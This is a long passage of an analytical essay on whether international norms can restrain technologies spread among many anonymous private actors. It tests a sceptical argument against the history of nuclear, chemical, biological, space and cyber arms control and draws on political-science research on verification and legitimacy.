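# Whether international norms can restrain technologies spread among many anonymous actors

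## The argument and the terms it uses

A government that wants an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard and expensive to make, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). An enrichment plant needs space and advanced machinery. Most governments need another government's help to build one, and outsiders tend to notice. A person who wants to break into a power station's control computers needs a laptop, an internet connection and either skill or a copy of somebody else's code, none of which outsiders would notice.

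International rules on weapons developed with governments and their weapons plants in mind. Since then, intrusion software, armed drones, printable guns and downloadable AI models have given private actors capabilities of military interest, and governments often do not know who these actors are. Observers disagree about whether a shared sense of proper conduct can restrain them, and sceptics argue that it cannot.

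### Norms, regimes and limits on weapons

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is written into law. This is the usual definition in political science, and Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) adopt it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. People who share a norm disapprove when somebody breaks it. Actors who break a norm they recognise therefore tend to explain themselves, and researchers can use these explanations to detect the norm. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept giving reasons for its landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that it would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. So a norm can exist while actors violate it, and its effect on conduct is a separate question. A norm can also be a bad standard, as the norms of slaveholders show.

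The phrase "a given kind of actor" matters as much as the word "proper", because a norm about how governments should behave may not apply to a student working at home.

A regime is the set of treaties, bodies, inspections and habits that uphold the norms in one field. *Why The World Needs To Police The Growing Anarchy Of Cyberspace* (Haass, 2017) calls for a cyberspace regime that would encourage some uses of the network and discourage others. Richard Haass was then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute.

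Arms control means agreed or tacit limits among states on developing, holding, transferring or using weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) treats it as a special case of regulation, in which states regulate themselves and no outside body can force a violator to comply. States rely instead on reciprocity, meaning that each side keeps the limit because the other does, and only as long as the other does. Some treaties add verification, which means checking whether parties keep their commitments.

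States can limit the development, possession, transfer or use of a technology, and they have often limited one of these and left another alone. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, they agreed not to develop or stockpile germ weapons. New START capped the strategic nuclear weapons that Russia and the United States each had deployed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mentions that treaty's recent expiry and concedes that any such agreement succeeds only if all its participants cooperate. Export-control lists restrict transfer. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) traces how policy makers started with items such as tanks, warships, semiconductors and lasers and later added intrusion software, which people use to break into other people's computers. When China and the United States agreed in September 2015 not to steal intellectual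 property, they limited what their hackers could do, but both countries kept their hackers.

These limits face different problems when the holder is a private person. A limit on holding cannot work until someone finds out who has the technology. A limit on transfer applies to the supplier, whom a government may know even when it does not know the customer. A limit on use usually takes effect after the act, when investigators must establish who carried it out, a task known as attribution.

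### Why actors obey, and how a norm spreads

An actor may obey a rule because it fears punishment, because obeying serves its interests, or because it believes it ought to. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), calls these mechanisms coercion, self-interest and legitimacy, and expects each to have different observable effects. Under coercion, rulers spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance is low "when the enforcing agent is not looking". A self-interested actor keeps weighing the gain from a breach against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, and breaks the rule when the gain is larger. An actor who finds the rule legitimate has internalised it, so obeying is a habit, while breaking the rule takes special thought and causes psychological discomfort.

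Legitimacy in this sense depends on what somebody believes, so a rule can be legitimate without being just. Beliefs about what is legitimate can also lead people to break a law that conflicts with them. Hurd presents the three mechanisms as ideal types that rarely occur in pure form, and adds that many arrangements people now accept as right were first imposed by force.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, used "legitimacy" differently. *"World Order," by Henry Kissinger* (Wyne, 2015) quotes an early passage in which he takes it to mean no more than an agreement among states on workable arrangements and on the permissible aims and methods of foreign policy. Legitimacy in this sense belongs to an order among major powers. Hurd also wrote about states, but his sense is the one that applies to private people, because even a lone hacker can have or lack a belief that one ought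 to obey.

Such a belief has to spread before it can restrain anybody, and Finnemore and Sikkink divide this process into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, their term for people with strong views about proper conduct, try to persuade governments. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross and so brought about the first Geneva Convention. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it even without much pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

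Women's suffrage followed this course. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Such an outcome is not guaranteed, since a powerful temperance campaign organised by many of the same people never reached its tipping point.

The actors in this account are states. A norm cascade depends on praise, censure and sanctions among governments that can identify one another and must keep dealing with one another. Finnemore and Sikkink also describe how professions instil norms in individuals, as medical training does in doctors, but those individuals are identifiable too.

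### Many, private, anonymous, pseudonymous

Discussions of hackers and home-made weapons tend to treat several features of the actors who hold these technologies as one, though each feature can occur without the others and causes its own difficulty.

"Many" refers to the number of actors involved. A larger number means more parties to persuade and watch, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* adds that an agreement is harder to hold together when one party's defection gives others a reason to defect. The number can also differ within a single technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares the governance of AI with earlier arms control, finds that few actors can afford to train the most advanced models, but that the lower and falling cost of copying and deploying existing capabilities increases the number of actors who matter.

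A "private" actor is a person or organization rather than a state. Private actors do not sign treaties or trade arms reductions with rivals, so reciprocity between states does not directly restrain them. International rules reach them, if at all, through a state's laws and police. Private actors are not necessarily anonymous; an arms manufacturer, for example, is easy to find.

An actor is anonymous when those who would punish or blame it for an act cannot trace the act to a person or organisation within their reach. Governments can be anonymous in this sense too. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes offensive cyber capabilities as fairly cheap, easy to deny and disproportionately useful to smaller powers. Anonymity can also be partial or temporary, since investigators may identify an attacker a year after the attack.

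A pseudonymous actor uses a lasting invented name. For example, a member of a hacking forum who is known only by a handle can build a reputation under it, and other members can shame or expel them. Informal penalties therefore still have some effect, but the law can't be enforced against the member until someone identifies them. The member can always drop the handle and start again under a new one, but would lose any standing earned under the old one.

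### Early statements of the worry

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. He argued that knowledge alone would be enough to use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, without large facilities or rare materials, and that this put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

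Kissinger, whose 1957 book on nuclear weapons had helped shape American arms-control policy, extended the worry to cyberspace in *World Order* (2014). Segal's *Kissinger on Cyberspace* reports his warning that one person with enough computing power could disable and perhaps destroy critical infrastructure "from a position of near-complete anonymity". Kissinger admitted that he knew essentially nothing about the technical side. Segal remarks that Kissinger was not swayed by sceptics such as Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay, who think that cyberattacks have limited effects and serve powerful states best. This is a weakness in the passage, because it credits a lone individual with a power that the sceptics attribute largely to governments.

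Kissinger wanted to combine deterrence with mutual restraint and with measures to keep governments from misreading one another. In a line Wyne quotes, he held that no international order is conceivable while cyberspace lacks international standards of conduct. These remedies are meant for states and do not address actors working alone.

Haass made the comparison in more detail three years later. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme requires resources, skills and space, outsiders can usually observe signs of it, and the victims of a nuclear attack could very probably trace it to its source and retaliate. In cyberspace, by contrast, there are "billions of actors", a few talented people can have real impact, and attackers can often disguise themselves, which weakens deterrence. The billions are everyone with a phone, tablet or computer on the internet, but far fewer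 people can do serious damage, which matters for any argument based on large numbers. Haass too addressed his proposals to governments, which would follow the rules themselves and stop anyone operating from their territory who broke them.

Later writers share this worry. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* rejects a ban on AI agents built for cyberwarfare as the main remedy, because code proliferates in a way that fissile material does not. It argues that a ban would not restrain the actors most willing to take risks, rogue states and cybercriminals, and might make defenders complacent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, counts misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, among the main dangers of powerful AI.

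### The argument in five premises

Put together and made explicit, the sceptical case runs as follows.

1. Restraint among states rested on few, identifiable parties and on equipment that others could see and withhold.
2. A norm changes an actor's conduct only if the actor has internalised it or if a breach costs the actor something.
3. Anonymous actors seldom pay for a breach.
4. In a large population, some people will not have internalised the norm.
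5. For some technologies, one breach is enough for disaster.

Therefore norms alone cannot restrain those technologies.

The derivation starts at premise 4, with a person who has not internalised the norm. If that person is anonymous, a breach will probably bring no penalty (premise 3), so the norm does not change their conduct (premise 2), and that one person may be enough (premise 5). Premise 1 is separate from this chain and answers the objection that norms have a good record: as Bostrom notes, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The sceptic replies that this record depended on conditions that anonymous people with light equipment do not meet.

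Premise 2 shortens Hurd's list. Internalisation corresponds to legitimacy, and "costs something" covers both coercion and self-interest. The cost may be a prison sentence, lost trade, a damaged reputation or the end of a rival's restraint.

Premise 4 leaves a gap, because most people who have never thought about the norm against spreading plague have no wish to spread one. The argument must also assume that someone the norm has not reached both wants to breach it and is able to. Bostrom expects this because, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great loss to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". The danger arises when so many people have the capability that some of them belong to this residual.

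Premise 3 hardly matters for members of the residual, because a penalty would not stop them even if the police knew who they were. Anonymity matters mainly for a larger and more ordinary group, the people who would break a rule for money or advantage if they expected to get away with it.

The word "alone" in the conclusion leaves open what norms might do in combination with policing, control over materials and services, or better defences.

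### Harms from one breach and harms that add up

Premise 5 limits the conclusion to single-breach harm, meaning serious harm that one violator is enough to cause. In a hypothetical example from Bostrom, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that would kill billions after release at a single point. The conclusion does not cover cumulative harm, which grows with the number of violators, so that even partial compliance helps. For example, each driver or factory adds a little to global warming, and Bostrom observes that there would be no problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive cars or cut down trees did so.

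Suppose a thousand people are able to break a norm, and 990 of them come to accept it. If the harm is cumulative and each person would have contributed equally, the harm falls by 99 per cent, which most governments would consider a great success. If the harm instead comes from releasing a dangerous agent, which any of the thousand could do alone, ten people could still release it, and the norm fails as soon as one of them does.

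Preventing the two kinds of harm also requires persuading different people. People cause cumulative harm for ordinary motives such as money, status and convenience, so a norm against it has to persuade ordinary people. Only somebody with very unusual values would release a doomsday pathogen, so a norm against doing so has to persuade the people least likely to share it.

Some cases fall under both headings, depending on the size of the disaster. Bostrom also asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomber could then destroy a city, which is single-breach harm, but it would take hundreds to devastate civilisation. If each bomber destroyed one city, a norm that cut their number from 300 to 30 would save 270 cities, though thirty would still be destroyed. The conclusion that norms cannot restrain a technology therefore applies fully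 only where a single act does all the damage.

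## Why arms control worked between a few states with heavy equipment

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that past restraint depended on having few, identifiable parties and equipment that rivals could see and suppliers could withhold. If both conditions were necessary, the history of arms control gives little reason to expect restraint with technologies that anyone can own. But other people might also show restraint if governments held back for some other reason, such as not wanting the weapon.

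### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) treats restraint as the exception even among states competing over weapons. In this account, restraint depends on how much governments want a limit (desirability) and whether they can keep one (feasibility).

States judge whether controlling a weapon is desirable by weighing its military value against its perceived horror. Bullets that leave glass in the body cause wounds that X-rays do not reveal, but they give armies no special advantage, so governments lose little by renouncing them. A weapon can also seem horrible because it endangers the political order. Popes banned the crossbow, which threatened the powerful, and the superpowers limited missile defences, which could have set off a costly arms race or tempted one side to strike first.

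A weapon's military value seems to affect whether states give it up more than the suffering it causes. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept theirs, while most governments have renounced chemical weapons and only pariah states have occasionally used them. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political usefulness of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This makes the ban on gas weaker evidence for the power of norms, although a taboo against gas may have helped as well. The ban is also limited evidence about private actors, because a weapon that is nearly useless to an army in battle may be very useful to a group that wants to terrorise civilians.

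Clarity is one of the four parts of feasibility. In wartime, governments have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on submarine warfare and aerial bombing. Formal legal status seems to matter little, since states broke binding law when they used poison gas in the First World War, and some informal agreements have held.

Governments must also be able to comply, which is hard because they control their own forces imperfectly. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War hoping to spare cities from bombing, and for a while both did. But a mistake by a few German aircrews ended this restraint. In August 1940 they flew off course and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side tried restraint again.

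The remaining parts are verification and the number of countries that must consent to an agreement. During the Cold War that number was often two, though a treaty can have many more members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) now has 191 signatories, but it came out of what Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow, each of which then pressured its own allies. So "few" in the first premise is best read as few parties whose refusal would prevent an agreement.

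### Restraint between enemies at war

According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation in kind, not because of the law. The political scientist James Morrow studied reciprocity in war, which is a hard test of it because the parties have no higher authority to appeal to.

Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and scored how far each side obeyed the rules in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Domestic institutions in democracies sometimes kept a government to a treaty after its enemy had broken it, but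 Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Treaties still made a difference, because reciprocity was stronger where both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification by itself was associated with better conduct only in democracies. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses game theory to explain why. A rule between enemies has to enforce itself, which requires that each side do best by keeping the rule as long as the other keeps it. It also requires a shared understanding of the rule, so that each side can predict the other's conduct. A public treaty can supply that understanding, but even a clearly written treaty will fail if a party gains by cheating whatever its enemy does.

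In the study, compliance was lowest in the areas where individual soldiers had the most scope to break the rules on their own. States have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, while limits on attacking civilians have generally failed and the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars but not others. A general can keep gas shells locked in a depot but cannot watch every soldier who takes a captive. The comparison is rough, because the areas also differ in how much an army gains from a breach. Still, the pattern appears even inside armies, where officers know who their soldiers are and can punish them. People outside any chain of command should therefore be harder to restrain by reciprocity between governments.

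### Seeing enough without showing too much

In peacetime, a government that doubts its rival's word can ask for an inspection. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman pointed out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020; quoted in Lamberth and Scharre) that an inspection that reassures one side may also reveal the other's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in an arms race or a war. A workable agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to expose cheating but discreet enough to protect other secrets. Where that is impossible, two governments can fail to agree on a limit that would benefit both.

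In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies leave room for such a level. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe looked at two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It is high when the military version looks different, when engineers develop it separately, when armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and when converting the civilian version takes a long time. Heavy armour and large guns distinguish a battleship from a freighter, but a lethal microbe may be the same organism that a laboratory keeps for peaceful research. The lower the distinguishability, the more closely inspectors have to look.

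Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judged it by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, because cheap technologies spread. High integration makes inspection more dangerous for the host. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn almost nothing about the host's tanks, but inspectors who visit a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also learn about the country's capacity to build every other kind, and perhaps about the power systems in its best commercial models.

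They then coded every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform, and checked their list against the text of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies, five of which changed so much over time that they count twice, making 29 episodes. The study excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not test proposals to control weapons through the supply of chips.

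| Zone | Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | Is the technology widely used? | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space weapons before 1970 |
| Detection constraint | No | Not in armed forces | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
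| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes, at least in armed forces or the economy | 16 | Limits in every episode, though in three of them only because victors imposed them on a defeated power |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification; none on cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles or space weapons after 1970 |

In the permissive zone, the technology poses few obstacles to arms control. Under a detection constraint, governments need close inspection but can accept it, because inspectors will learn little else. Under a disclosure constraint, they want to keep inspectors out and usually can, because intelligence services can recognise the weapons from a distance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without any inspections. When states did need inspectors for widely used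 weapons, they restricted the inspections. Under the Korean armistice, teams could count arms only at designated ports of entry, and inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended after a set period.

In the dead zone, governments need to inspect each other closely to tell whether the other side is cheating, but they cannot allow this without exposing much of their own armed forces and industry.

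Vaynman and Volpe rate the fit between theory and outcome as strong in 23 of the 29 episodes. This rating deserves some caution because they assigned the codes themselves, and the outcomes were already on record. The dead zone also provides less evidence than it appears to. It includes motor vehicles, for example, but governments do not seem to have considered limiting them, so little can be learned from that case about why talks fail. Better evidence comes from two histories in which the same technology changed its character.

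### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American analysts could already see the Soviet launch sites through reconnaissance satellites, but they could not tell which rockets were for war, because the Soviet space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities. Washington therefore asked to inspect both civilian and military sites, but Moscow refused and the talks failed.

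Over the next few years, space launchers and missiles became more distinct. Launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads, continued to burn liquid fuel, and flew from well-known centres surrounded by a lot of equipment. Missiles went into hardened underground silos at isolated sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

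The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments, the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the first two changes made a deal more attractive, but point out that they don't explain why verification stopped being an obstacle. The 1971 estimate attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets rather than to better cameras. This is good evidence against the satellite explanation, though nobody can completely separate the causes using a single case.

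Early satellites did few things, and military ones looked and behaved differently from scientific ones. When states agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence to verify compliance. A 1966 American report had judged that the Soviets would find it extremely hard to hide bombs in orbit.

During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, so a vehicle that could approach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they could not find a way to prove that it was. Inspection might have settled the question, but by then armed forces used satellites for navigation,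 targeting and surveillance, and businesses had begun to depend on them too. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk. Further talks failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89.

In June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, the same two governments signed SALT II on ballistic missiles. In 1987, while another round of anti-satellite talks was failing, they agreed on elaborate inspections for intermediate-range missiles. The successes and the failures involved the same few, identifiable parties. Satellites were also costly and easy to track, and few countries could launch them. The first premise should therefore require that rivals can see the equipment and either tell what it is for or be willing to let inspectors find out.

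### What the dead zone means for cheaper technologies

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the "dead zone", where a technology has many civilian uses and its military versions are hard to tell from civilian ones, for the whole period they coded, which begins in 1969. Drones entered it only in 2006. Until then, military drones were easy to recognise and had few civilian counterparts, and states managed to limit them using their own intelligence gathering. Commercial competition then made small unarmed drones cheap, useful and hard to tell from military ones.

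The study covers only dealings between governments, which failed to agree on limits for these technologies even with known partners. Vaynman and Volpe call a technology highly integrated when it has a low price and many civilian uses, and these same traits put it into the hands of private people. The technologies that spread most widely will therefore often be those on which states find it hardest to make treaties.

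That supports the sceptic on treaties that limit who may build or own something, but it does not settle whether norms on use can work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a dead-zone technology should manage behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an act without inspecting anyone's factory or source code. However, a government can then respond only after the damage is done. This may be tolerable for cumulative harm. For single-breach harm, it helps only if the prospect of a response deters the act, which requires being able to identify who is responsible.

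They predict that states will not be able to tell military AI systems from civilian ones without access to their inner workings, and will refuse each other that access. Lamberth and Scharre agree that a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, but think some narrower limits are feasible if states regulate features that others can observe from outside (such as a weapon's size or payload), accept intrusive inspections, or restrict computing hardware. The disagreement is largely about whether negotiators can find a part of the technology that is easier to inspect than the whole, as they did in the nuclear field.

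### Following the uranium and plutonium

Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology a low score for distinguishability, because a bomb programme and a power programme share most of their equipment. Inspection still worked because there was a bottleneck in the materials.

Natural uranium cannot be used for the core of a bomb until an enrichment plant raises the share of one isotope. The alternative, plutonium, forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant must separate it from the rest. Every route to a bomb therefore requires one of these two kinds of plant, so Asterisk names their products as the limiting factor and the plants as the places that need special scrutiny. The same plants also serve civilian power stations. As a result, an American official explained in 1967, outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility on their own but could rarely tell what was going on inside it.

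The NPT deals with this by permitting the plants and banning the weapon. States without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and separate plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that the material stays in peaceful use. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where, the plant records what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements.

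If a store begins the year with 500 kilograms of some material, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. If inspectors find 540, someone has to establish whether the missing ten kilograms were measured imprecisely, are stuck in the equipment, or were removed. This accounting makes it risky to remove material secretly from a declared plant, and inspectors don't have to judge anyone's intentions.

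Under a basic agreement with the IAEA, countries themselves declare which materials and facilities are open to inspection, so inspections don't cover a plant that nobody has declared. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Robichaud thinks that a careful and patient cheater would still probably succeed. A state can also stay within the rules while building the ability to make a weapon at short notice.

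Governments accepted this intrusion because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from Western nuclear firms, but they raised no military concern beyond the nuclear programme. They even thought inspection could give the Soviet Union less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

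### Chemical plants, laboratories and agreements without inspectors

Chemical and biological weapons were harder to control by the same method, because the industries behind them reach into much of the economy. For a long time states avoided the problem by limiting only use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where the enemy would notice them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying it that it would stop binding them if another country violated it, so it worked as a promise not to use these weapons first.

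The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sent inspectors into chemical plants. Chemical companies pressed for limits on what the inspectors could see, to protect trade secrets, and the negotiators agreed on a system that states could accept. The convention has had violators, but Lamberth and Scharre count it among the most effective arms control agreements.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and states' reports on their own activities are voluntary and unchecked. In 2001, major powers blocked a protocol that would have added verification. Vaynman and Volpe treat the convention as a partial confirmation of their theory, since it is an agreement in the dead zone that exists but cannot work.

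Their two properties do not fully account for the contrast. Their table gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. In both cases, military and civilian uses look alike, armed forces use the weapons for few tasks, and civilian industry uses the technology everywhere. Yet they put chemistry among the cases where inspection is possible and biology in the dead zone. The most likely explanation is a difference of degree that a score of "high" or "low" cannot capture. Biological agents are microscopic, and some have several peaceful uses, so even an inspector inside the building may find little to count. If that is right, biology lacks the kind of bottleneck that uranium and plutonium provide, even though a single release could be enough to cause serious harm.

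*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, held in a database at Uppsala University, by how closely the parties are monitored. At the strictest level, an independent body such as the IAEA has the right to check compliance. At the next level, states report on themselves, and below that they only have a forum in which to raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no provision for oversight, so a sceptic might ask whether verification matters at all.

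The Uppsala count suggests that states often sign agreements without oversight clauses, but they can still monitor one another by other means. The naval treaties had no inspectors because intelligence services could measure a battleship from outside the shipyard, and Vaynman and Volpe found eight technologies that states limited by relying solely on such methods. The count also records only what agreements provide, not whether governments obeyed them. It refutes the claim that states never sign without inspections, but it doesn't show that they keep their promises when violators can hide.

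### Were the materials ever really out of reach?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, raises the most serious objection to the first premise. Export controls assume that governments cannot build enrichment plants if suppliers refuse to help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, the machine now most often used to enrich uranium. The basic design dates from the 1960s, and Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now build it without foreign assistance or controlled materials, and that others would have great difficulty detecting a secret programme. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports the finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many developing countries could probably match.

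In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp says that limited access to equipment stopped holding most governments back in the 1970s and 1980s. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build nuclear weapons. Kemp argues that most governments did not want a bomb badly enough to lose their economic and security ties with countries that opposed it, and that many had come to see doing without one as part of responsible conduct.

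In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery gives more weight to the difficulty of using what a buyer has acquired, and stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and cannot write down. A buyer cannot get this knowledge from blueprints and parts, and also needs engineers, a suitable industry and competent management, which many of the governments most eager to buy lacked.

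The test case is A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European fuel company Urenco, used them in Pakistan's programme, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that his network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though many accounts say it greatly sped it up. The plans were incomplete and described a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine to pursue it and took about six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two on average. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence services could follow them. American and British agencies penetrated the network, tracked a cargo from the factory to a ship they intercepted in 2003, and shut the network down.

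This is a convincing account of Khan's customers, but it answers only part of Kemp's case. The comparison of six years with two is Kemp's own estimate, and it implies that a country content with a modest design could succeed quite quickly without help. Kemp accepts that poor organisation held back Libya and perhaps Iraq. Montgomery also lists several countries, including Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, whose programmes seem to have stopped early because they lacked a strong motive. The two agree more than their conclusions suggest. Poor organisation and a lack of know-how stopped or delayed some governments, but more chose to stop.

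The first premise puts too much weight on withholding equipment, but the evidence strengthens its other half, that arms control involved only a few states. The motives Kemp describes belong to governments with alliances, trade and reputations to lose, and other governments could threaten those things because they knew whom to threaten. Robichaud lists similar restraints on nuclear weapons: security guarantees for allies, sanctions, the threat of air strikes, and a shared norm among states that signed a treaty under their own names. An anonymous person has none of these ties at stake. Lacking a motive to do harm restrains such a person as well as it restrained Sweden, but nobody can strengthen that restraint by offering an alliance or cutting off trade.

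Montgomery's point about know-how does not apply well to software either. Someone who bought centrifuge parts from Khan still had to build a working plant, whereas a copy of a finished program already runs, even if using it well takes skill.

### Verified treaties by late 2026

The conditions that favoured arms control during the Cold War did not make its treaties last. According to Wan and colleagues, states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The treaty that had rid the superpowers of intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, after the one limiting missile defences had already ended.

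New START, one of the two verified agreements of the 2010s, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the Trump administration did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked on a new framework. The association campaigns for disarmament and is sharply critical of the administration. The administration says a new agreement should include China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that Beijing has little reason to agree because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000.

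Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks or timetable. Putin remarked that the statement would not force any country to comply. Their three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same declaration about nuclear war in 2022, and the five have formally discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

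New START met nearly all the conditions in the first premise. It had two identified parties and covered large missiles that satellites could see and inspectors could visit. It lapsed because the United States no longer wanted a limit that left out China. Having few parties and visible weapons made it possible for the two governments to restrain each other, but both still had to be willing, and once Washington insisted on including China, a third government had to be willing too.

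## What a sense of legitimacy adds to self-interest

According to the sceptic's second premise, a norm works only if actors have internalised it or fear the consequences of breaking it. When a government such as Sweden's forgoes a weapon it could have built, it may be acting from conscience, afraid of losing allies, or have little use for the weapon. To show that a sense of legitimacy made a difference, researchers need cases in which the other motives were weak or favoured building the weapon.

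### Telling a norm from fear or convenience

One such case is a war against an enemy that cannot reply in kind. If a government does not use its worst weapon in such a war, the reason cannot be fear of retaliation with the same weapon, although it may fear a wider war or the loss of allies. Minutes of closed meetings help distinguish these motives, because they record the objections officials raised when they had no public to impress. Memoirs are less reliable, since former officials may exaggerate how much moral objections influenced them.

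Denials and excuses after a breach reveal less about motives. A denial is good evidence that breaking the rule has bad consequences for violators, but because it may be entirely cynical, it is weak evidence that they believe in the rule.

### Nuclear weapons the United States did not use

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald applied the first two tests to American decisions in four wars. By "taboo" she means a widely shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first, not just the fact that nobody has. She concedes that it is hard to establish why something did not happen, and she claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though it may not be the largest part.

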